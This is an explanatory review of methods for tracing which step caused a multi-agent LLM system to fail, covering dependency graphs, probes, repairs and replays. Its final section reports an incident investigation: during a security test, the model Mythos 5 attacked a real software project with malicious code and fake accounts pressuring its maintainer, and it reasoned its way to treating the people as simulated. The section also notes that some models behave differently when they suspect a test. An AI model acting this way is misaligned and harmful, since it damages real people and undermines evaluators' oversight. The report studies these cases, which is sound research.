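In a dependency graph, each step is a node, and an edge runs from one step to another if the second used the output of the first. A plain list of steps leaves out these connections. To trace a wrong answer, a search starts at that answer and follows the edges backward, collecting every step that contributed to it.

In an invented example, a team of agents has to work out the cost of carpeting a hall, plus 10% for fitting.

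| Step | What happened | Steps it used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks for the area of the hall and the price of carpet | None |
| 2 | A search agent opens the building's data sheet, which gives the area as 180 m² | 1 |
| 3 | A reading agent reports the area as 130 m² | 2 |
| 4 | The search agent tries a carpet shop's website and gets an error message | 1 |
| 5 | The search agent finds a price of €20 per m² at another shop | 1 |
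| 6 | A calculating agent multiplies 130 by 20 and gets €2,600 | 3, 5 |
| 7 | The calculating agent adds 10% and gets €2,860 | 6 |
| 8 | A writing agent gives €2,860 as the answer | 7 |

The search goes from step 8 to step 7, then 6, then 3 and 5, and finally 2 and 1. B-HXP would keep one action per round, but this search follows both the area and the price. The search skips step 4, although the error message there is the most conspicuous problem in the log.

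The next task is to compare each remaining step with its inputs. Steps 6, 7 and 8 are correct given what they received. Step 3 is the only one with a correct input and a wrong output, so it is the decisive step. If the reading agent had reported 180, the same calculation would have given the correct answer, €3,960. Steps 1 and 2 are not to blame, even though step 3 depended on them, because neither contains a mistake.

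This rule finds nothing if the data sheet is out of date, since every step then agrees with its input. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run. Step 2 retrieves outdated data, steps 6, 9 and 13 process it correctly, and the contradiction becomes visible only at step 18. The graph leads back to step 2, but someone still has to discover that the data was old.

### Is this program slicing?

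Programmers have used a similar technique, program slicing, since Mark Weiser described it around 1980. A backward slice starts with a variable that has the wrong value at some line of a program and keeps only the lines that could have affected it. A dynamic slice does the same for one run.

A line can affect the variable by computing a value that later lines use, which is called data dependence, or by deciding whether later lines run, which is called control dependence. Agents have both kinds of dependence. The figure of 130 m² passes from step to step as data, while the planner's request determines what the search agent does. Control dependence would also bring step 4 back into the trace, because the search agent tried a second shop only after the first website failed.

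A program's code determines these links, but in a log someone has to infer them from the text, and each agent may have seen the whole conversation and used any part of it. Treating every step as dependent on all earlier ones would be safe, but it makes the graph useless. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested graph-based methods under this assumption in *RecordRoute*. One method ranked the steps in chronological order, so it scored exactly the same as always choosing the first step.

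A slice also includes everything that influenced the result, whether right or wrong, so a method for finding mistakes needs a second stage to check whether each step was correct. A slice can't include a step that never happened. If the question had asked for the cost with underlay and no agent had looked up the underlay's price, no edge would lead to the missing search.

### Ranking steps by their place in the graph

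*AgentTrace* ranks the steps without using a language model. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to their recipients, and data to the steps that use them. It then searches backward from the error through at most ten links and gives each step it finds a score:

score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Structural features include how many steps depend on a given step, and content features include words such as "error" and "maybe". Flow features cover changes from one agent to another, and confidence features cover how sure the agent sounded.

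In a test on 550 artificial failures of 8 to 15 steps, each with one planted mistake, *AgentTrace* ranked the step with the mistake first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. It took 0.12 seconds per log, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

These results provide little evidence about backward tracing. The graphs have about 11 nodes on average, so a limit of ten links rarely excludes anything. Only 12% of the edges show that a step used another step's data, while 61% record only that one action by an agent followed another. Position alone found 87.3% of the mistakes, while structure alone found 34.5%. Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, who developed the method, planted 60% of the mistakes in steps 2 and 3, which rewards a preference for early steps. Wang argues that early planning decisions also have outsized effects in real systems. That is plausible, but a test on artificial failures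 can't confirm it.

The printed formula also makes the 87.3% hard to understand. The position score averages four features. Two of them are the step's position counted from the start and from the end, which add up to the same number for every step, so together they can't favour any step. The other two are the step's distance to the error and its depth in the graph. If depth means distance from the start, these also add up to the same number for every step when the steps form a simple chain.

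GraphTracer has agents cite the earlier outputs they use, so it can build the graph while they work. The graph's nodes are the pieces of information that later steps cite, and these cover about half of all steps. If a finished log lacks these citations, another language model has to find the links. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* instead takes the links from a model's attention patterns, which show how strongly the model relates each part of the text to earlier parts. It then passes signs of error back along these links.

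After the backward search, GraphTracer gives each candidate v an impact score:

impact(v) = α × (number of steps that use v) + (1 − α) × (share of paths to the answer that pass through v)

In the carpet example, ranking steps by impact score would never put the misreading at step 3 first. Steps 3 and 6 each produce output that one other step uses, but every path to the answer passes through step 6, and only some pass through step 3. So the impact score can suggest an order for checking the steps, but it can't identify the mistake. To identify it, GraphTracer estimates whether correcting each candidate would have led to the right answer.

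GraphTracer's final system is a language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained on about 2,000 labelled failures. Half of its reward was for naming the right source, and half for reconstructing the path from that source to the failure. Without being given the right answer to the task, it found the exact step in 44.4% of the generated trajectories and 28.0% of the hand-crafted ones, and these figures rose to 50.0% and 28.6% when it was given the answer.

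### Judging steps by what should have happened

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that narrows the search in three stages. A language model first divides the log into subtasks and records each one's goal, prerequisites, relevant evidence and criteria for success. CHIEF then checks the subtasks in reverse order. Within each subtask that fell short, it checks the agents, and then the individual steps of each suspicious agent.

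This usually leaves several candidates, so CHIEF examines where their errors came from. If a step had valid inputs, CHIEF attributes the error to that step. Otherwise it follows the data back to the step that first turned valid input into a wrong result. It discards mistakes that a later step corrected.

CHIEF handles loops separately. If a planner keeps giving the same command despite repeated error messages, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. If the planner tries new approaches and the agent carrying them out keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent.

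Wang and colleagues tested these parts separately, with the right answer supplied. The graph alone raised step accuracy from 13.5% to 24.6% on the generated trajectories and from 5.2% to 19.0% on the hand-crafted ones. The complete method reached 52.0% and 29.3%, respectively. CHIEF divides a task into subtasks with the help of worked solutions to similar questions, which it retrieves from the same two collections as the questions in Who&When. Wang and colleagues excluded the question being tested, but someone debugging an unusual system may have no such solutions to retrieve.

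*FALAT* begins by describing how the task should have gone, based on the question, the agents, their tools and the wrong answer. The model that writes this description doesn't see the steps in between, because a run built on an early mistake can look perfectly consistent. FALAT then picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. In the carpet example, the labels would apply as follows:

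- *Follow-up*: step 7 builds on the result of step 6. If the earlier step is already wrong, blame passes back to it.
- *Error shift*: step 3 turns a correct figure into a wrong one, so it stays on the list.
- *Redundancy*: step 8 repeats the figure from step 7.
- *No influence*: step 5 doesn't use anything from step 3.
- *Dead end*: nothing uses the output of step 4.
- *Correction*: this would apply if a later agent had reread the data sheet and replaced 130 with 180. The misreading would then drop off the list.

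FALAT keeps the three most likely steps and checks whether each one introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. It chooses the earliest step that meets both conditions, then compares it with the two steps on either side. The comparison is meant to stop the language model from justifying its first plausible choice. With GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the link labels lowered step accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on generated trajectories and from 22.2% to 18.8% on hand-crafted ones. The second difference is about two trajectories.

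*DeFA* builds two graphs. The first records how steps used earlier information. A language model infers rules for routine exchanges, such as how to match a tool request to its result, and an ordinary program applies them to the log. The model then adds links that depend on meaning, such as a calculation that uses a figure from an earlier page. The second graph shows how an error spread, and contains only suspicious steps, their sources and their effects. For long logs, *DeFA* reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. Like *DeFA*, *SIRCA* (2026) separates links that show where information was used from links that show where errors were passed on.

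In one of its experiments, the researchers gave the language model the same candidate steps and evidence but removed the links that showed how the error spread. Step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of trajectories in both cases, so accuracy fell because the model chose among them less accurately. Because only the links changed, this is better evidence for tracing than a comparison of complete systems, which differ in many other ways.

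EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, first traces backward through the log from the wrong answer to find the relevant steps. It then reads those steps in chronological order and notes where an error appears, spreads, changes or disappears. This forward pass helps separate the origin of an error from steps that only passed it on.

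EMFA also searches separately for loops, because dependency links can miss them. For example, an agent that scrolls through the same page ten times may pass on no false information. Without the loop search, EMFA's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the generated trajectories, which have at most ten steps, but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the much longer hand-crafted ones.

### Which method finds the most mistakes?

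The table below gives each method's exact-step accuracy on Who&When. Where a paper reports scores both with and without the right answer, the table uses those without it. The last column averages the scores for the two groups, weighted by their sizes (126 and 58), so that the other methods can be compared with DeFA, which reports only a combined score.

| Method | Language model | Generated | Hand-crafted | Combined |
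|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| CHIEF, tested by its developers | DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% | 40.5% |
| CHIEF, tested by FALAT's developers | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% | 23.8% |
| CHIEF, tested by FALAT's developers | MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% | 30.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 35.2% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
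| GraphTracer | Its own 8B model | 44.4% | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | | | 52.7% |

FALAT's best scores are 46.0% on generated trajectories and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. In the tests by its developers, CHIEF's best scores were 37.3% and 17.0%. FALAT was ahead with every language model they tried. (The text of *FALAT* attributes CHIEF's 17.0% to DeepSeek V3.2, but its table of results lists it under MiniMax 2.5.)

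CHIEF's own developers report 45.6% and 29.3%, which are practically the same as FALAT's best scores. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and this may explain part of the gap. It is unclear whether FALAT is better until someone runs both methods under the same conditions and reproduces CHIEF's published scores.

The hand-crafted group is also too small to separate the leading methods. Each of its 58 trajectories is worth 1.7 percentage points. EMFA beats CHIEF's published score by 3.45 points, or two trajectories. If a method's true accuracy is about 30%, chance alone would typically move its score by about 6 points.

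EMFA did worse with newer language models. It reached 50.0% on the generated trajectories with GPT-4o but only about 40% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Its prompts may suit GPT-4o particularly well, which would partly explain the higher score.

DeFA has the highest combined score. Its developers ran it and seven baselines with the same language models, and it beat the best baseline by 9.2 points with GLM-5.2, 9.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 7.6 with Qwen3.8-Max. The baselines didn't include CHIEF, FALAT, GraphTracer or EMFA, so some of DeFA's lead over these four may come from newer language models.

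DeFA's advantage is smaller when the failure only needs to be located approximately. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled step in 69.0% of trajectories, compared with 72.8% for all-at-once. With the other two models, DeFA was ahead by 3.2 and 8.1 percentage points. The graphs mainly help to distinguish the right step from nearby ones.

Long trajectories remain difficult. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11 to 32 steps but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. FAMAS, which reruns the task repeatedly, had the highest hand-crafted score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 41.4%. It had access to the right answer and used almost eight times as many tokens (units of text) as CHIEF.

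### Planted mistakes are easier to find

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains trajectories in which researchers planted an error. Methods score much higher on it. With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once method finds the exact step in 69.7% of a sample of 300 text trajectories, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. DeFA finds it in 80.3%.

In November 2026, Duan and colleagues reached 90.9% on the full set of 6,257 text trajectories without using a dependency graph. Their program, RecordRoute, represents each step by the words and short strings of characters in it. During training, it compares pairs of steps from the same trajectory and learns weights that give the decisive step a higher score than the others. For a new trajectory, it scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. This takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

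This works surprisingly well for a program that never checks whether one step follows from another. In an ablation, Duan and colleagues removed the question and masked the content words in the log, and accuracy was still 86.8%. The program can't have detected a misread figure or a false claim without the subject matter, so it probably relied on differences in form between planted errors and ordinary steps.

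On failures that occurred naturally, RecordRoute found the exact step in 27.1% of trajectories from the TraceElephant benchmark and 37.5% of 126 trajectories from Who&When. Both scores are higher than those of the other trained methods in the comparison. Trajectory length explains little of the drop on Who&When, where trajectories average about nine steps, compared with six in Who&When Pro. The amount of training data may explain more, since RecordRoute learned from about 100 labelled failures in Who&When and about 5,000 in Who&When Pro. But all-at-once, which needs no training data, also does far better on planted errors than on natural ones.

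The program also transfers poorly to new kinds of agent systems. Duan and colleagues trained it on seven of the eight systems in Who&When Pro and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each system. Over all the trajectories, it found 49.0% of the decisive steps, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

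## How can a claimed cause of an agent's failure be checked?

One way to check a claimed cause is to compare it with the judgment of experts who read the logs. The accuracy figures on Who&When all measure this agreement. Another way is to ask a language model whether repairing that step would have made the run succeed. The most direct way is to make the repair and run the agent again.

In the invented carpet example, an agent misread a hall's area as 130 square metres instead of 180, and the team gave a price of €2,860 instead of €3,960. A method that identifies the misreading as the cause may agree with human annotators, but the annotators may be wrong. If a language model judges that correcting the area would have fixed the price, its judgement is a prediction of an outcome nobody has observed. Replaying the run with the correct area does produce an outcome, but the new run may differ from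 the original in ways unrelated to the correction.

### Why do people disagree about the decisive step?

To label the decisive step, an annotator has to find the mistakes and then imagine how the run would have gone without each one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take considerable expertise in the task's subject.

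Annotators can also agree on the facts but disagree about what an agent should have done. Suppose the agent had read the area correctly from an out-of-date data sheet. One annotator might blame the agent that opened the sheet without checking its date, while another might blame the planner for not asking for a current figure. Omissions, such as a price that no agent looked up, are even harder to assign to a step.

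The earliest mistake may not be the only one either. Suppose the calculating agent also added 1% for fitting instead of 10%. Correcting only the area gives €3,636, and correcting only the percentage gives €2,860, so the right answer requires both corrections. In a benchmark with one label per trajectory, the label would probably be the misreading, and naming the percentage error instead would count as incorrect.

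Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. With five agents and 29 steps, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right about the agent and about a 3% chance of being right about the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-crafted trajectories and the right step in 35.7%. With a step-by-step prompt, Qwen 7B, a much smaller model, named the right agent in 46.4% and never found the right step. A developer who knows only the agent can check its instructions, but doesn't know which step to start a replay from.

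### What do a model's internal states contain?

The same study tested whether models do badly because they lack the information or fail to use it. The researchers ran the logs through seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. At the end of each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that it computes as it reads. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers, to score the labelled decisive step higher than the others.

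They also tried grafting, an intervention on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. They selected up to five heads whose attention most often fell on the labelled step, and up to five that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. For a new log, the intervention picks a step by a vote across the first group, then adds a signal for that step's number to the second group.

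The table shows how often four of the models found the exact step.

| Model | Generated: best prompt | Probe | Grafting | Hand-crafted: best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

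Probes and grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both groups of trajectories. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the evidence that the models know the decisive step is weaker than the name suggests. The probes learned from labels on the same benchmark, so they could have detected anything that tends to accompany a labelled step, such as the type of message. RecordRoute, which uses only words and short strings of characters, found 37.5% of the decisive steps in the generated trajectories, not far below the probes. The study doesn't compare its probes with a text-based classifier like this. Grafting also depends on labels, because the researchers used them to choose the first group of heads.

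The researchers also tested five commercial models using only a prompt. Only two, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Opus 5, did better than every probe on both groups of trajectories. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the generated trajectories and 35.7% of the hand-crafted ones. These scores are far above the all-at-once scores that *DeFA* reports for three other recent models. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

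SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, also uses hidden states but trains without step labels. It needs only a collection of runs that are known to have failed. Most steps are ordinary even in those runs, so SOAP looks for steps that don't fit the usual patterns. It averages the hidden states within each step, finds the main directions in which steps vary, and selects a band of these directions. Each step then gets a base score:

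base score = 1 / (average squared projection onto the band + a small constant)

The projection measures how strongly a step follows the patterns in the band, so a step that follows them weakly gets a high score. Later steps may look even stranger than the mistake they inherited, so SOAP adds a second term:

final score = base score + γ × average base score of later steps

The average gives more weight to later steps that attended more to the step in question, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, an early mistake with a base score of 0.6 gets a final score of 1.0 when the steps that build on it average 0.8. One of those later steps has a base score of 0.8 but leads only to ordinary steps averaging 0.2, so its final score is 0.9 and the early mistake now ranks first.

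With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the generated trajectories and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. ErrorProbe, the best of the other methods, found it in 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. On the Magentic-One trajectories in the TraceElephant benchmark, however, SOAP reached 23.2%, while ErrorProbe reached 28.3% with GPT-4o.

SOAP still needs some labels in practice. Its developers used a labelled fifth of each dataset to choose the band, γ and other settings, and they also used labels to judge whether its answers were correct. They kept half of each dataset for testing, which left only 29 trajectories in the hand-crafted set.

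### Can a language model judge a repair?

*SIRCA* checks possible causes by proposing repairs and estimating whether they would have worked. In an example from the paper, an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40, without checking the configuration. It uses the same value at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the configuration specifies 42.

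SIRCA starts from this complaint. If there is no complaint, it writes a substitute from what is known about the failure. A language model labels earlier steps by their part in the problem: step 5 introduced the error, step 12 passed it on and step 20 displayed it. SIRCA links the steps in a graph that leads to the complaint, and the model proposes up to four repairs, such as reading the configuration at step 5.

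To evaluate a repair, SIRCA deletes the repaired steps from the graph and measures how much this weakens the paths to the complaint. It evaluates combinations of up to three repairs with the formula

repair score = 0.50 × path strength blocked + 0.35 × sufficiency + 0.15 × minimality − penalty for extra repairs

Sufficiency is an estimate of how fully the repair resolves the complaint, and minimality is high if the repair changes little. The final ranking also depends on how responsible each step appears to be.

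Blocking paths can't distinguish the source of an error from the place where it became visible. In the example, deleting step 20 would block every path, because the user saw the result only there. SIRCA therefore depends on the model's labels and estimates to favour step 5. The graph also comes largely from the same model's reading of the log, so it isn't independent evidence.

On Who&When, SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of the generated trajectories, compared with about 32.5% for CHIEF, the best baseline in that test. On the hand-crafted trajectories, it beat the step-by-step prompt by about 3 percentage points, or fewer than two trajectories. Its score on the hand-crafted trajectories ranged from 22.4% to 31.0% in a separate comparison of five language models.

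The developers also collected 50 trajectories from agents that work on telecommunications networks and labelled one or more root causes in each. SIRCA found 36.4% of the labelled causes on average, about 9 percentage points more than the all-at-once prompt, partly because it named more steps. But only 19.6% of the steps it named were labelled causes, compared with 23.2% for the prompt. These tests compare the named steps with human labels. The developers didn't carry out the repairs, so it's unknown how often the predicted fixes would have worked.

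### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run to find which steps were necessary. It deletes one step, repeats the other recorded actions in the same order, and records which of them have become impossible. If the task still succeeds, the deleted step and the later steps that depended on it were redundant. Liu and Belle remove actions from a history in the same way in their definition of a cause.

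In one example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean knife on a side table. It searches two drawers, finds a knife on the countertop, washes it and delivers it.

| Deleted step | Later steps that become impossible | Does the task still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: go to drawer 1 | 1: open drawer 1 | Yes |
| 2: go to drawer 2 | 3: open drawer 2 | Yes |
| 4: go to the countertop | 5, 7 and 9 | No |
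| 5: take the knife | 7 and 9 | No |
| 6: go to the sink | 7 | No |
| 7: clean the knife | None | No |
| 8: go to the side table | 9 | No |
| 9: put the knife on the side table | None | No |

The middle column shows how the steps enabled one another. Without the trip to the countertop, the agent can't take the knife, so it can't clean the knife or put it down. The outcome has to be checked too, because without the cleaning in step 7, every later action is still possible but the knife on the table is dirty.

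The order of the deletions can affect the result. The procedure starts with the first step and leaves redundant steps out of all later replays. If the agent had washed the knife twice, the first wash would count as redundant because the second was enough, and the second would then count as necessary. The achievement causal chain would instead include the first wash, after which the knife stayed clean.

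A more serious limitation is that the replay repeats the recorded actions without asking the agent to choose again. The two drawer searches are redundant only in hindsight, since the agent didn't yet know where the knife was. The test can't evaluate steps that only gather information, because the later actions already reflect what the agent learned. In the carpet example, deleting the step that read the data sheet would leave the calculation 130 × 20 unchanged. Wen and colleagues therefore count all steps that only gather information as necessary by default.

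The test also requires a successful run and an environment in which the same actions always have the same results. To judge steps in failed runs, Wen and colleagues train a classifier on the labels from successful ones. Its accuracy was 95.1% on successful household runs, where replays supplied the right answers. On failed runs it was 85.0%, but the researchers had to use GPT-5.2 as the judge there, so that figure again depends on a language model's opinion.

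### How many replays are enough?

A proper test of a repair lets the agent continue from the repaired step and make its own choices. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed. One successful rerun after a repair therefore proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the repair.

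Suppose that an agent succeeds in 50% of reruns without a repair and in 70% with it. With n runs in each condition, the typical error in the measured difference is

√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n]

With 10 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 21 percentage points, about as large as the 20-point effect. With 90 runs each, it is about 7 points. An observed difference of more than 14 points would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and if the true difference were 20 points, the observed difference would exceed 14 about 80% of the time. So the comparison takes roughly 90 runs in each condition, or 180 in total. A repair that raised the success rate from 10% to 90% would need only a handful of runs.

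Testing all 30 steps of a trajectory this way would take 5,400 runs, and one or two useless repairs would probably look effective by chance. If a backward trace first narrows the search to three steps, 540 runs are enough. But if the trace misses the real cause, the replays won't test it.

These runs measure how much a repair changes the chance of success. They don't show how the repair would have changed the recorded run, because that requires holding the run's random choices fixed.

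Some agents can't be rerun in their real environment because their actions can't be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. Researchers then have to simulate the environment, and the agent may behave differently if it notices the simulation.

### Replaying an attack on a real software project

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real investigation of this kind. In July 2026, the institute was testing whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it called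 the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it attacked because it thought they were part of the simulation.

The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests this explanation. A rerun from the beginning could easily have missed the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. At that rate, ten reruns would have about a 10% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions, even with nothing changed.

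The researchers resumed the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses of websites and tools. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

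| What the summary contained | Answers to direct questions | Behaviour when the task resumed |
|---|---|---|
| More than about four edits | Usually that an attack would be harmful and against the rules | Attacked as often as before |
| All 16 edits | Same | Attacked in every run |
| All 16 edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Not reported for this condition | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. A lack of information about the maintainer therefore doesn't explain the attack, at least from this point in the run. The explicit prohibition reduced attacks so much that 25 runs are enough to show the effect, although three attacks remained.

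The results don't rule out a mistaken belief as a cause, because the researchers changed the evidence and couldn't set the belief directly. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and often for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its plan.

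These replays start after Mythos 5 had chosen the maintainer as its target and prepared the attack, so the edits test only what would have stopped it at that stage. To find out which earlier step led to that choice, the researchers would have to resume the run from a point before it, and many of those replays might never lead to an attack.

Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did better, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain why it held back. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from these replays because it recognised the simulation too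 often for its behaviour to be informative.
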